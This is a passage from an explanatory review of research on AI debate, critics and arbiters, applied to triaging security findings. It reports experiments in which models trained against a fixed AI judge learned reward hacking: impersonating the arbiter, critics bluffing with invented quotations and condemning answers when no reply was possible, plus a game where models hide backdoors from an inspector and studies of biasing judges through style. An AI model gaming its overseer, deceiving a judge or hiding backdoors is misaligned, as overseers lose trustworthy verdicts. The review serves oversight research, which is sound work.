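Five pairings are also too few to separate the two conditions. Both held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show what happens when a good critic is paired with a careless arbiter, or a poor critic with a careful one. The three successful pairings were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues warn that their test of the critic does not apply directly to debates with assigned sides.

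### Which mistakes the critic corrected

Most of the gain came from the arbiter rejecting more wrong answers. As a share of all verdicts, false positives were 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower after debate than after consultancy in the three successful pairings, while false negatives changed by less than three points. For the larger Qwen pairing, this means the arbiter endorsed about 61% of the wrong answers after consultancy and 33% after debate.

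Accepting false findings is the mistake a triage team most needs to reduce, but the effect on its queue would depend on what share of findings are real. Suppose the Qwen arbiter's rates applied to 1,000 findings, of which 50 were real. It would accept about 48 of the real ones with either method. It would also accept around 580 false findings after consultancy and 315 after debate, so precision would rise from 8% to 13%. Developers would have far fewer findings to read after debate, but most would still be false.

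The critic's effect also depended on the arbiter's starting bias. Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini 3 Flash endorsed answers too readily when they saw them without any argument. After reading the critic's opening statement, the Qwen arbiter endorsed wrong answers 35 points less often and right answers about as often as before. Opus 4.5, by contrast, rejected many right answers to puzzles it couldn't solve. The critic's opening made it endorse right answers 33 points more often, but also wrong ones 8.5 points more often.

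Opus 4.5 could improve in this way only because the critic was free to agree with the proposer. If a security arbiter dismisses too many real findings, an optimistic agent that always argues for dismissal can't correct it. The correction would have to come from the pessimistic agent or from a critic without an assigned side.

### Rebuttals and stronger arbiters

Elasky and colleagues also tested the four formats with two arbiters on the same programming problems. Both rows use Qwen3.5-122B as the proposer and critic, and the scores are macro-F1.

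| Arbiter | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 |

In all three successful pairings, the arbiter did as well after reading one statement from the critic as after a full debate with rebuttals, and the two methods gave the same verdict for 94% to 99% of answers. With the smaller Qwen arbiter, a full debate cost about six cents a problem and the shorter version two, not counting the cost of producing the original answer. In the weakest pairing, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to endorsement and 28 the other way, but the score didn't improve.

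This result may not apply when an agent can bring in new evidence between turns. In the programming problems, the participants had everything they needed from the start, so a good critic could make its best point at once. In the image-parser example, the pessimistic agent found `make_thumbnail` only after its opponent had cited `open_image`. A rebuttal is more useful when it prompts an agent to search the repository again than when it restates the argument.

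A stronger arbiter made the critic less valuable. When the arbiter saw only the answer, replacing Qwen3.5-35B with the 122B model raised the score by 14 points, which is most of the 18.5 points that the smaller arbiter gained from the critic's opening. With the larger arbiter, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. A team that pays for a critic should therefore check whether a better arbiter would help more for the same money.

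Part of debate's original lead came from the arbiter's prompt, which contained several instructions to be sceptical, including one to find a concrete failing input before rejecting a program. Without those instructions, the smaller arbiter did about eight points better when it heard only one side, and its scores after hearing a critic barely changed. The instructions seem to have encouraged it to invent failures. In one debate, the proposer and critic both rightly said that a program worked, but the arbiter claimed that it overwrote the last item of a list, even though the line of code just before the write prevented this.

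Extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. When Elasky and colleagues gave the arbiter a second consultant that wrote and defended its own answer, the larger Qwen pairing improved by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points and the smaller one lost 5.6. They ran this comparison only on code and describe it as preliminary.

### People and AI models as arbiters

Carro and colleagues asked whether arguments could correct an arbiter's existing beliefs. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten subjects such as supersonic aircraft, exoplanets and nuclear fusion. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements over three turns of up to 100 words each. Each arbiter chose a statement before and after reading the debate, so its first answer served as a baseline.

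The study included 507 human judgements in five experiments, but the main result for debate comes from 92 people. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 19 people switching to the right statement and four abandoning it. Among the 80 people who talked to a single consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than it did after debate.

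The gain after debate is statistically significant, but the 92 people started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished with 53 right answers, seven more than guessing would give on average. Debate corrected many more people than it misled, but the group's answers were still far from reliable. Reading a debate on one question didn't significantly improve their answers to a related question.

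The results for AI arbiters were mixed, even before the researchers tried to give them false beliefs:

| Arbiter | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

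Consultancy did not help Claude Sonnet 4 either, lowering its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate could add little because the models had already learned many of the facts in training. If an arbiter starts with the correct answer, a debate with assigned sides can only leave that answer unchanged or persuade the arbiter to abandon it. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, apparently gave up its correct answers easily.

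The researchers then prompted some arbiters to hold false beliefs about a subject. With this prompt, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told the arbiter both to answer from its assigned viewpoint and to change its mind if it heard good enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

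The comparison suggests that, in triage, hearing both sides is more likely to help when the arbiter lacks a fact than when it has to give up a belief. An arbiter lacks many facts about a company's private code if it has never seen that code. But if it has learned to associate a certain function with buffer overflows, it may still suspect a particular call after an optimistic agent has shown that the call is safe.

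### Panels and weighted votes

Carro and colleagues also combined arbiters into panels. They formed the human panels afterward, putting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The accuracy of a majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study. Individual accuracy among the same 216 people rose by only about 13 points, so voting added to the effect of the debate.

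People who read a debate were correct 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more. A security team could use a similar threshold to decide which findings need another look, if confidence also predicts accuracy for its own arbiters.

Letting people discuss the debate afterwards made no difference, with accuracy at 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

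With AI arbiters, neither voting nor weighted voting significantly improved accuracy, and seven arbiters did no better than three. Requiring a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Arbiters in the minority tended to switch to the majority's view whether they were right or wrong. In three-member panels that did not have to agree, arbiters prompted with the true belief abandoned it 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for those prompted with the false belief.

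Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels made up of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas panels of identical models got slightly worse. But each arbiter in the mixed panels also had a different invented personality, so the experiment can't show whether the mix of models was responsible. The researchers did not test voting in mixed panels.

### A growing gap in ability

In most of these experiments, the agents are more capable than the arbiter. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of that gap's size in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. In the Elo system, which is used in chess, a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's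 general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers.

In the debate game, the arbiter was the overseer. More capable models were better arbiters, but debaters' ratings changed little with general ability. This pattern held for three of the four question sets and was mostly absent in the fourth.

A second game is closer to security work. One model hides a backdoor in a Python program, and another inspects the program for anything suspicious. As the models' general ability increased, the attackers' ratings rose faster than the inspectors' ratings. Stronger attackers more often wrote a backdoor that worked and still passed the program's tests, but they were no better at hiding a working backdoor.

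Engels and colleagues used the ratings to estimate how likely a chain of oversight is to succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every check must succeed. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of links, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for the backdoor game. Both estimates were lower when the system at the end of the chain was stronger.

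These figures are projections from fitted curves, and the debates were about general knowledge and reading, not code. The inspector in the backdoor game worked alone, so the difference between 51.7% and 10.0% doesn't show what adding a critic to a code review would do. Most triage systems also need only one link.

The projections are compatible with the finding that a critic helps only if it is better than the arbiter, because the critic has to be better at identifying wrong answers, and the arbiter still has to be able to check the critic's reasons. Gemini 3 Flash was far behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at solving puzzles, but could verify an objection when given one. A team's choice of arbiter therefore depends less on a model's general ranking than on whether the model can follow an argument about the team's own code.

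### A check to run on labelled findings

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample before using debate. A security team can build this sample from past findings that maintainers have confirmed or rejected, and hide the outcomes from the agents. Recent or private findings are better than famous ones, because a model may remember a published vulnerability from its training. The team should also include plenty of confirmed findings, even if they are rare in its queue, and correct the results for the base rate afterwards.

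The labels need checking first. When Elasky and Nakasako ran an earlier version of their debate on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the arbiter's false-positive rate was 90%, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. They traced the problem to faulty tests and unclear specifications, and a later review found at least one flaw in 57% of the tasks. Security labels can be wrong in similar ways, for example if the project has since raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability.

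The team can then record three verdicts for each finding: the arbiter's verdict alone, the critic's own verdict, and the arbiter's verdict after reading the critic's argument. All three should have the code and tools that they would have in use. Suppose the sample has 100 real and 100 false findings, with these results:

| Verdict | Real accepted | False accepted | Precision if 10% of findings are real |
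|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter alone | 90 | 60 | 14% |
| Critic alone | 88 | 25 | 28% |
| Arbiter after hearing the critic | 87 | 30 | 24% |

The critic is clearly better than the arbiter here, and the arbiter uses its criticism. But the critic alone does at least as well as the two together, so the team should consider giving it the final decision. It would also help to test a stronger arbiter working alone, since that too might match the pair.

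Counting changed verdicts in both directions also helps. If an arbiter dismisses 34 false findings it had accepted before hearing the critic, and accepts four it had dismissed, the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. If it also dismisses five real findings it had accepted and accepts two it had dismissed, the net loss of three could easily be due to chance.

A reviewer can test whether the arbiter checks the critic's claims by reading a sample of its verdicts, including the correct ones, to see whether it opened the files the critic cited. A more direct test is to give the arbiter a few objections known to be false, such as a claim that an existing caller checks a length when it doesn't. An arbiter that accepts those objections would probably accept the same mistake from a real critic.

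A team that uses assigned sides should also run the last comparison with the full debate, because good results with a critic that is free to agree may not carry over to an agent that must object. The team should test again whenever it changes the model or prompt. The simpler prompt improved the Qwen arbiter's judgement when it heard one side, but it lowered the gpt-oss arbiter's score in every format by between two and seven points, partly because that arbiter began returning verdicts in a form that the software couldn't read.

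## How an arbiter is led to the wrong verdict

An arbiter with a good critic and full access to the code can still decide wrongly. It may favour one verdict before it reads any argument, or respond more to how an argument is written than to what it establishes. An agent may also have learned which errors the arbiter makes, although this requires some process that rewards agents for winning.

### Arbiters that accept almost everything

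AI arbiters often agree too readily with whatever they are checking. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Language models wrote feedback to help the students fix them, and human experts marked the comments from six of the models as valid or invalid. Fourteen models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the same comments.

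Most of the 14 accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. The bias is easy to miss because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. An arbiter that accepted 96% of the valid comments and rejected 25% of the invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less than the roughly 92.5% it would get by accepting every comment unread.

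A majority vote doesn't help when most voters lean the same way. Together, the 14 models rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues therefore proposed a minority veto, under which a comment counts as invalid if at least four of the 14 models reject it. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. They needed the experts' labels to find that four worked best, so a security team would have to set its own threshold using findings it already knows to be valid or invalid. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examines the strictest veto, in which a panel accepts an AI-written database query only if every member approves it.

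Suppose the same rates applied to 100 security findings, of which 20 are real:

| Arbiter | Real accepted | False accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| One typical model (96% and 25%) | 19.2 | 60 | 24% |
| Veto by four of 14 models | 19.1 | 55.3 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 16.8 | 37.2 | 31% |

The typical model would let through 79 findings, 60 of them false. The veto would remove only about five more false findings, even though it needs 14 verdicts on every finding. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected more of the invalid comments than any other model (53.5%) but accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%). It would raise precision more than the panel would, but it would also dismiss about two more real vulnerabilities.

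These rates may not carry over to security. The students' programs were all known to be faulty, so an arbiter had some reason to believe a comment that described a fault. In security reports, much of the code works as intended. The models are also more than a year old. Not all arbiters lean towards acceptance, either. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, Opus 4.5 rejected many correct puzzle answers.

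The wording of the question may also affect the verdict. If an arbiter tends to agree with whatever it is checking, asking whether a finding is real will produce false positives, and asking whether the refutation is sound will produce false negatives. A team can test for this by asking the arbiter both questions separately about each finding. If it often answers yes to both, its verdict depends partly on the question.

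Jain and colleagues also used the labelled feedback to estimate each arbiter's two rates and correct for them. When they calibrated on five labelled sets, their estimates of the share of valid comments were at most 1.2 percentage points off, compared with 2.8 for the veto. A security team could use the same method to estimate a queue's base rate. The typical model in the table accepts about 79% of the findings, and correcting that figure for the model's two rates gives a base rate of 20%.

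But this estimate is sensitive to small errors when an arbiter accepts nearly everything. The typical model would accept 75% of the findings if none were real and 96% if all were, so an error of two points in its acceptance rate would shift the estimated base rate by almost ten points. The correction also gives only a total and doesn't identify which accepted findings are false.

### When style changes the verdict

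*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way an argument is written can change people's verdicts. The researchers used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to use one of four devices: anchoring (using early information to frame what follows), logical fallacies, jargon or greater length. They did this for the right side as often as for the wrong one.

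Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect. On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

| Device | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

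No single device had a statistically significant effect, and the study can't show whether some work better than others. The result for length is also hard to interpret because the longer arguments included an extra supporting reason.

The average shift probably overstates what these devices would do in ordinary debates. Liu and colleagues first showed every rewritten debate to six AI arbiters. They kept a debate only if at least one arbiter moved towards the side using the device and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or explain that a technical term added nothing. The study shows that people respond to these devices, but it did not test how well a live opponent could counter them.

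Only 30% of people correctly identified which side had used a device, and 11% identified the device itself. Those who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, while everyone else chose it 63% of the time. Recognising a device may protect people from it, but the researchers asked only after the verdict, and people may look harder for tricks in an argument they have already rejected.

Speaking order may have mattered even more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed for each story, so the gap may reflect differences between the two pairs of stories. In Carro and colleagues' earlier study of AI debaters, the AI judge usually favoured the second speaker, so a team can't assume the same position always has the advantage.

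AI arbiters have similar weaknesses. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight models on LLMBar, a benchmark in which an arbiter chooses between two answers. When the answers swapped places, the smallest model changed its verdict 32% of the time and the strongest models 12% to 15% of the time. Adding harmless filler to an answer also affected the strongest models less, with a bias score of about 0.13, compared with 0.55 for the smallest. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases, including biases towards length, authority and an assertive tone, and found that even strong arbiters were highly susceptible to several.

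A security system's prompt can unintentionally create differences in style that mislead the arbiter. Suppose the prompt asks the pessimistic agent for a name, a reason and an impact for every weakness, and asks the optimistic agent for a short reply. The arbiter will then read more text and more technical terms from the pessimistic side, whether or not each finding is real.

### Training against a fixed arbiter

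Training can make these weaknesses much worse. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If an AI arbiter sets the reward and makes consistent errors, the model can learn to exploit those errors. This is called judge hacking, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward).

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. (Kenton was also the first author of the 2024 comparison of open debate with open consultancy.) Their team at Google DeepMind used competition-style maths problems, which have known answers, so they could tell when the arbiter was wrong. Each debate had three steps:

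1. A generator writes a solution with a final answer.
2. A critic reads the solution and comments on it.
3. A weaker model, the arbiter, reads both and decides whether the final answer is right.

The arbiter gives eight separate verdicts. The generator's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both the generator and the critic and learns from both roles. The arbiter, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is frozen, so it doesn't learn from the debates.

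The researchers compared this with training the generator against the arbiter without a critic, and with training it on the known answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter without a critic | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while reward rises |
| Arbiter with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

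The version without a critic resembles Roger's open consultancy. The agent learned to win with wrong answers, although Roger had hoped it would do best by choosing the truth. It began to write comments that impersonated the arbiter or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The arbiter's written reasoning also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

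With a critic, this impersonation did not develop, and the arbiter's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same for much longer. The generator still took shortcuts and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed.

The critic raised peak accuracy by only about two points, which closed 45% of the gap between training with the arbiter alone and training on known answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't fall afterwards. When nobody has the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

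Some of this stability could come from slower training, which could delay reward hacking by itself. Kenton and colleagues trained the debating model with a learning rate four times lower to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator.

### The critic can exploit the arbiter too

The result depended on limiting the length of the critic's comments. In preliminary runs without a limit, the comments became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post with the same title as the paper, that accuracy then collapsed. They attribute the critic's advantage to being able to adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the generator has to prepare for any possible attack.

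Kenton and colleagues then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and accuracy was similar. The limits applied only to what the arbiter saw, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate. The researchers acknowledge that a limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error clearly.

Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and mention only errors that changed the answer, while another asked for the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way. They often conceded early in training but rarely did later. They pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems.

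The team also trained critics separately, using the known answers. Critics learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the arbiter of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the arbiter's verdicts may have been too noisy, or that it rarely changed its verdict. In security, a critic could likewise recognise a false finding but fail to persuade the arbiter. This is another reason to test whether the critic should make the final decision.

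### An extra round for a weaker arbiter

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker arbiter. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the generator learned to exploit the weaker arbiter faster than it had exploited the standard one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator answer the critic helped more, raising accuracy nearly to that of the standard arbiter with only a critic.

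When the generator could not reply, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. These bluffs often convinced the arbiter. When the generator could reply, the arbiter focused more on the mathematics, even though the replies were often full of capital letters and accusations.

In preliminary tests, the extra rebuttal round made no difference with the standard arbiter. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals did not help their stronger arbiters, but they did not help the weakest one either. The results may differ because Elasky's agents were prompted, while Kenton's critics had learned to bluff and so gave the generator more to correct. A security team has more reason to add a rebuttal round if its optimistic agent often misquotes the code and its arbiter does not check the quotes.

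### Critics that learned spurious objections

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a less encouraging result. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, the critic learned to attack correct solutions and a weak arbiter increasingly rejected them, although the generator still became more accurate. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to call a solution correct at first and then condemn it in its final statement, when the generator could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with a stronger arbiter.

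Kenton and colleagues point to several differences between the experiments:

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debating model | Qwen3-30B-A3B | A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model |
| Problems | MATH, an easier set | A harder, private set of competition-style problems |
| Room to improve at the start | Little, so they shortened the model's reasoning | Enough without shortening it |
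| Limit on length | 768 tokens for each piece of text | 50 to 150 words for the critic's visible comments |
| Arbiter's verdicts during training | Became less accurate | Stayed about as accurate |

A token is usually a little shorter than a word, so Wells's critic could write several hundred words. Kenton and colleagues emphasise that their problems were harder and their models more capable. But their own critic also came to dominate when they removed the word limit, so the limit may explain much of the difference. The two experiments are more consistent than their headline results suggest. In both, a critic rewarded only for defeating the generator exploited the arbiter unless something prevented it. Neither experiment tested the differences one at a time, and Wells and colleagues reported their main results from a single random seed.

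Whether a debate succeeds also depends on what it is supposed to produce. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that, after training, their team keeps only the generator's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as its attacks make the generator more accurate. By that standard, even the experiment by Wells and colleagues was a partial success. Security triage, however, uses the arbiter's verdict, so a good report from the pessimistic agent doesn't help if the optimistic agent persuades the arbiter to dismiss a real vulnerability.

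### What applies to agents that only have prompts

Most security systems do not train their agents against the arbiter, so there is no reason to expect a pessimistic agent to start impersonating it after a few thousand findings. The evidence on agreeableness, length and speaking order applies more directly, because these weaknesses are the arbiter's own and do not depend on how the other agents learned to argue.

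The stable accuracy that Kenton and colleagues found is not evidence that a prompted critic makes triage more accurate, because the benefit appeared over the course of training. In their preliminary runs, a frozen critic that did not learn alongside the generator worked no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. Prompted critics may still help in triage, because the generator in those runs was learning to defeat the arbiter and a security team's pessimistic agent usually isn't.

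But a team can put similar pressure on an arbiter without training a model. It can generate ten versions of an argument and send the arbiter the most persuasive one, or keep rewriting the pessimistic agent's prompt until the arbiter accepts more of its findings. Both methods select arguments that succeed with one arbiter. Gould and colleagues (2026), cited by Kenton and colleagues, tested this kind of selection instead of training. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting the critic's most successful attacks added little. When improving a prompt, it is safer to compare its results with confirmed outcomes than with the arbiter's verdicts.

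Outsiders can learn from the arbiter's verdicts too. Someone who submits many bug bounty reports and sees which ones succeed gets both a reward and feedback, much like a model in training.

A model may also bring habits from its developer's training that help it persuade an arbiter. Kenton and colleagues repeated their training with a fifth of the problems and found that skill at persuading the arbiter carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. They suggest that an arbiter may make similar errors on many questions, while each problem needs different mathematics. Their experiment does not show whether such habits also work on a different arbiter.

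### Panels, length limits, swapped order and citations

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), a theoretical paper cited by Carro and colleagues, argues that an arbiter's consistent errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a jury of different arbiters could reduce this risk. An argument that exploits one arbiter's error may fail with another, but only if the arbiters make different errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that voting added little because the models' errors were not independent.

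Length limits have the best direct evidence, though it comes from training. A security team could set the same limit for both sides and apply it only to what the arbiter reads, so the agents can still investigate the code for as long as they need. 100 words may be enough to identify a missing length check but too few to follow a value through six functions. The team could exclude file names and line numbers from the count so that agents don't have to omit that evidence to stay within the limit.

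To test for order effects, a team can give the arbiter the two sides' arguments in both orders and send the finding to a person if the verdict changes. If verdicts changed as often as they did for the strongest models on LLMBar (12% to 15%), a person would review about 120 to 150 of every 1,000 findings. The rate may differ for debates, because LLMBar tests models on comparing two answers. If the agents reply to each other, reversing the transcript would make the replies hard to follow, so the team would have to run the debate again with the other agent starting. A verdict that stays the same can still be wrong, because an agreeable arbiter may accept a false finding in either order.

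Citations address a different weakness by giving the arbiter something to check besides the writing. A tool that verifies quotations, such as the one in Khan's experiments, would catch invented quotations like those the critics in Kenton's experiments used against the weaker arbiter.

However, AEGIS's rule that every claim must cite a line made it harder to argue that a check was missing. A fairer rule would let an agent cite the place where the check should be and the routes it searched. In the image-parser example, the pessimistic agent could cite the copy in `read_comment` and the call from `make_thumbnail`, and the arbiter could confirm that nothing between them compares the length with 256.

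People may also judge better when they focus on the evidence instead of the presentation. Among the 242 participants who explained their verdicts to Liu and colleagues, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The first group may have been more careful readers, so this doesn't show that telling people to look for physical evidence would help. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that people complete before giving a verdict, covering the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections. In a security debate, the checklist could require the arbiter to record which cited lines it opened and whether an attacker can reach them.

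## More rounds, more agents or a simple vote

Many papers on "multi-agent debate" study discussion followed by a vote, with no assigned sides and usually no arbiter. This research is relevant to security debates because it compares discussion with simply counting the agents' first answers, which takes much less computation.

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, mainly using three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate.

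| Method | Arithmetic | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One agent that reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Three agents, vote only | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Three agents, discussion | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Discussion's four-point lead over voting in school maths is about the size of the sampling error, but its lead in arithmetic is much larger. Discussion also requires at least six answers, compared with three for a vote among the same agents.

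In some cases, every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done. Du and colleagues also found the agents rather "agreeable". Prompts that made them less ready to agree led to longer discussions and better answers.

### Why discussion may add nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of having several agents from the effect of letting them talk. In their model, each agent holds some points for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the agent's points. After each round, the agent adds one point to an answer for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

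Suppose an agent has S points and a probability p of answering correctly, so pS of its points belong to the right answer. If n agents with the same p answer, np of them will be right on average. The agent's new probability is then, on average:

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. An agent may become more or less accurate in a particular discussion, but the model predicts no average gain, however many rounds there are.

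Suppose a finding is real and three agents each start with three points for "real" and two for "false", so each has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows what can happen when they answer, read all the answers and answer again.

| Agents first answering "real" | Probability | Each agent's new chance of being right | Chance that a new vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% | 31.6% |
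| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75.0% | 84.4% |
| Weighted average | | 60.0% | 64.2% |

A vote before the discussion is right whenever two or three agents answer "real", which happens 64.8% of the time. This is 4.8 points more accurate than a single agent, but the discussion then lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. By then the agents have all read the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

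Adding independent agents helps more than adding rounds. With five agents, the first vote would be right 68.3% of the time. But voting strengthens whichever answer the agents already favour, so if each agent had only a 40% chance of being right, a vote among three would be right 35.2% of the time.

### What the proof leaves out

The agents in this model count answers without judging the reasons for them. An agent that cites the unchecked route through `make_thumbnail` has no more influence than one that never looked for it. The proof also requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents it reads, which holds if the agents start out identical and all read one another.

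Debate can make the agents more accurate if they can check evidence. Suppose each "real" answer counts double in the example, because the other agents can open `make_thumbnail` and confirm the route. Each agent's average chance of being right then rises from 60% to 66%, and a new vote is right 72% of the time. If the "false" answers count double instead, perhaps because they are better written, each agent's average chance falls to 53%.

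So the theorem shows that discussion helps only if right answers tend to persuade more than wrong ones. It doesn't cover debates with assigned sides, because those agents don't revise their verdicts.

### Votes and discussions in experiments

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of each of two small models on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. These are the average scores when every agent could read all the others:

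| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote only | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote's higher average with Qwen came entirely from arithmetic (99% against 76% after two rounds of discussion) and school maths (94% against 89%). Discussion was slightly ahead on four of the other five benchmarks and tied on the fifth. With Llama, the vote won on five of the seven. In a smaller test with three GPT-4 agents, the two methods never differed by more than about 1.5 points.

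Individual agents did not always keep the steady accuracy that the model predicts. On formal logic, the Qwen agents' average accuracy fell from 49% in the first round to 40% in the fifth.

These results may conflict with those from 2023 partly because of how the researchers marked the answers. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers from the agents' text with the earlier method, discussion beat voting on school maths by 75% to 67%. When they told the agents to put their final answers in a fixed format, voting won by 94% to 89%. Some of discussion's original gain may therefore have come from answers that were easier for the scoring program to read.

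They also tried to make agents more likely to keep right answers. Locking every right answer in place raised Qwen's five-round average to 82.9%, but this requires knowing which answers are right. A practical version let agents keep any answer that matched the majority. With two rounds, it averaged 76.3%, still slightly below the vote without discussion.

### Agents that abandon right answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied groups that mixed stronger and weaker models. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each group's vote before discussion with its vote after two rounds. Each group answered samples of 100 questions from three benchmarks, and the researchers repeated the test five times.

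The vote after discussion was less accurate in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Many of the losses were small enough to be due to chance, but the largest was not. In that case, a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on a test of general knowledge. Having a majority of stronger agents didn't prevent losses. A group of two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral agent did slightly worse after discussion on every benchmark. School maths was the exception, with six of the ten groups improving.

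Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to give up a right answer when neither of the other agents shared it. If only one agent had found `make_thumbnail`, it would be in this position, and changing its answer would remove the one useful fact from the discussion.

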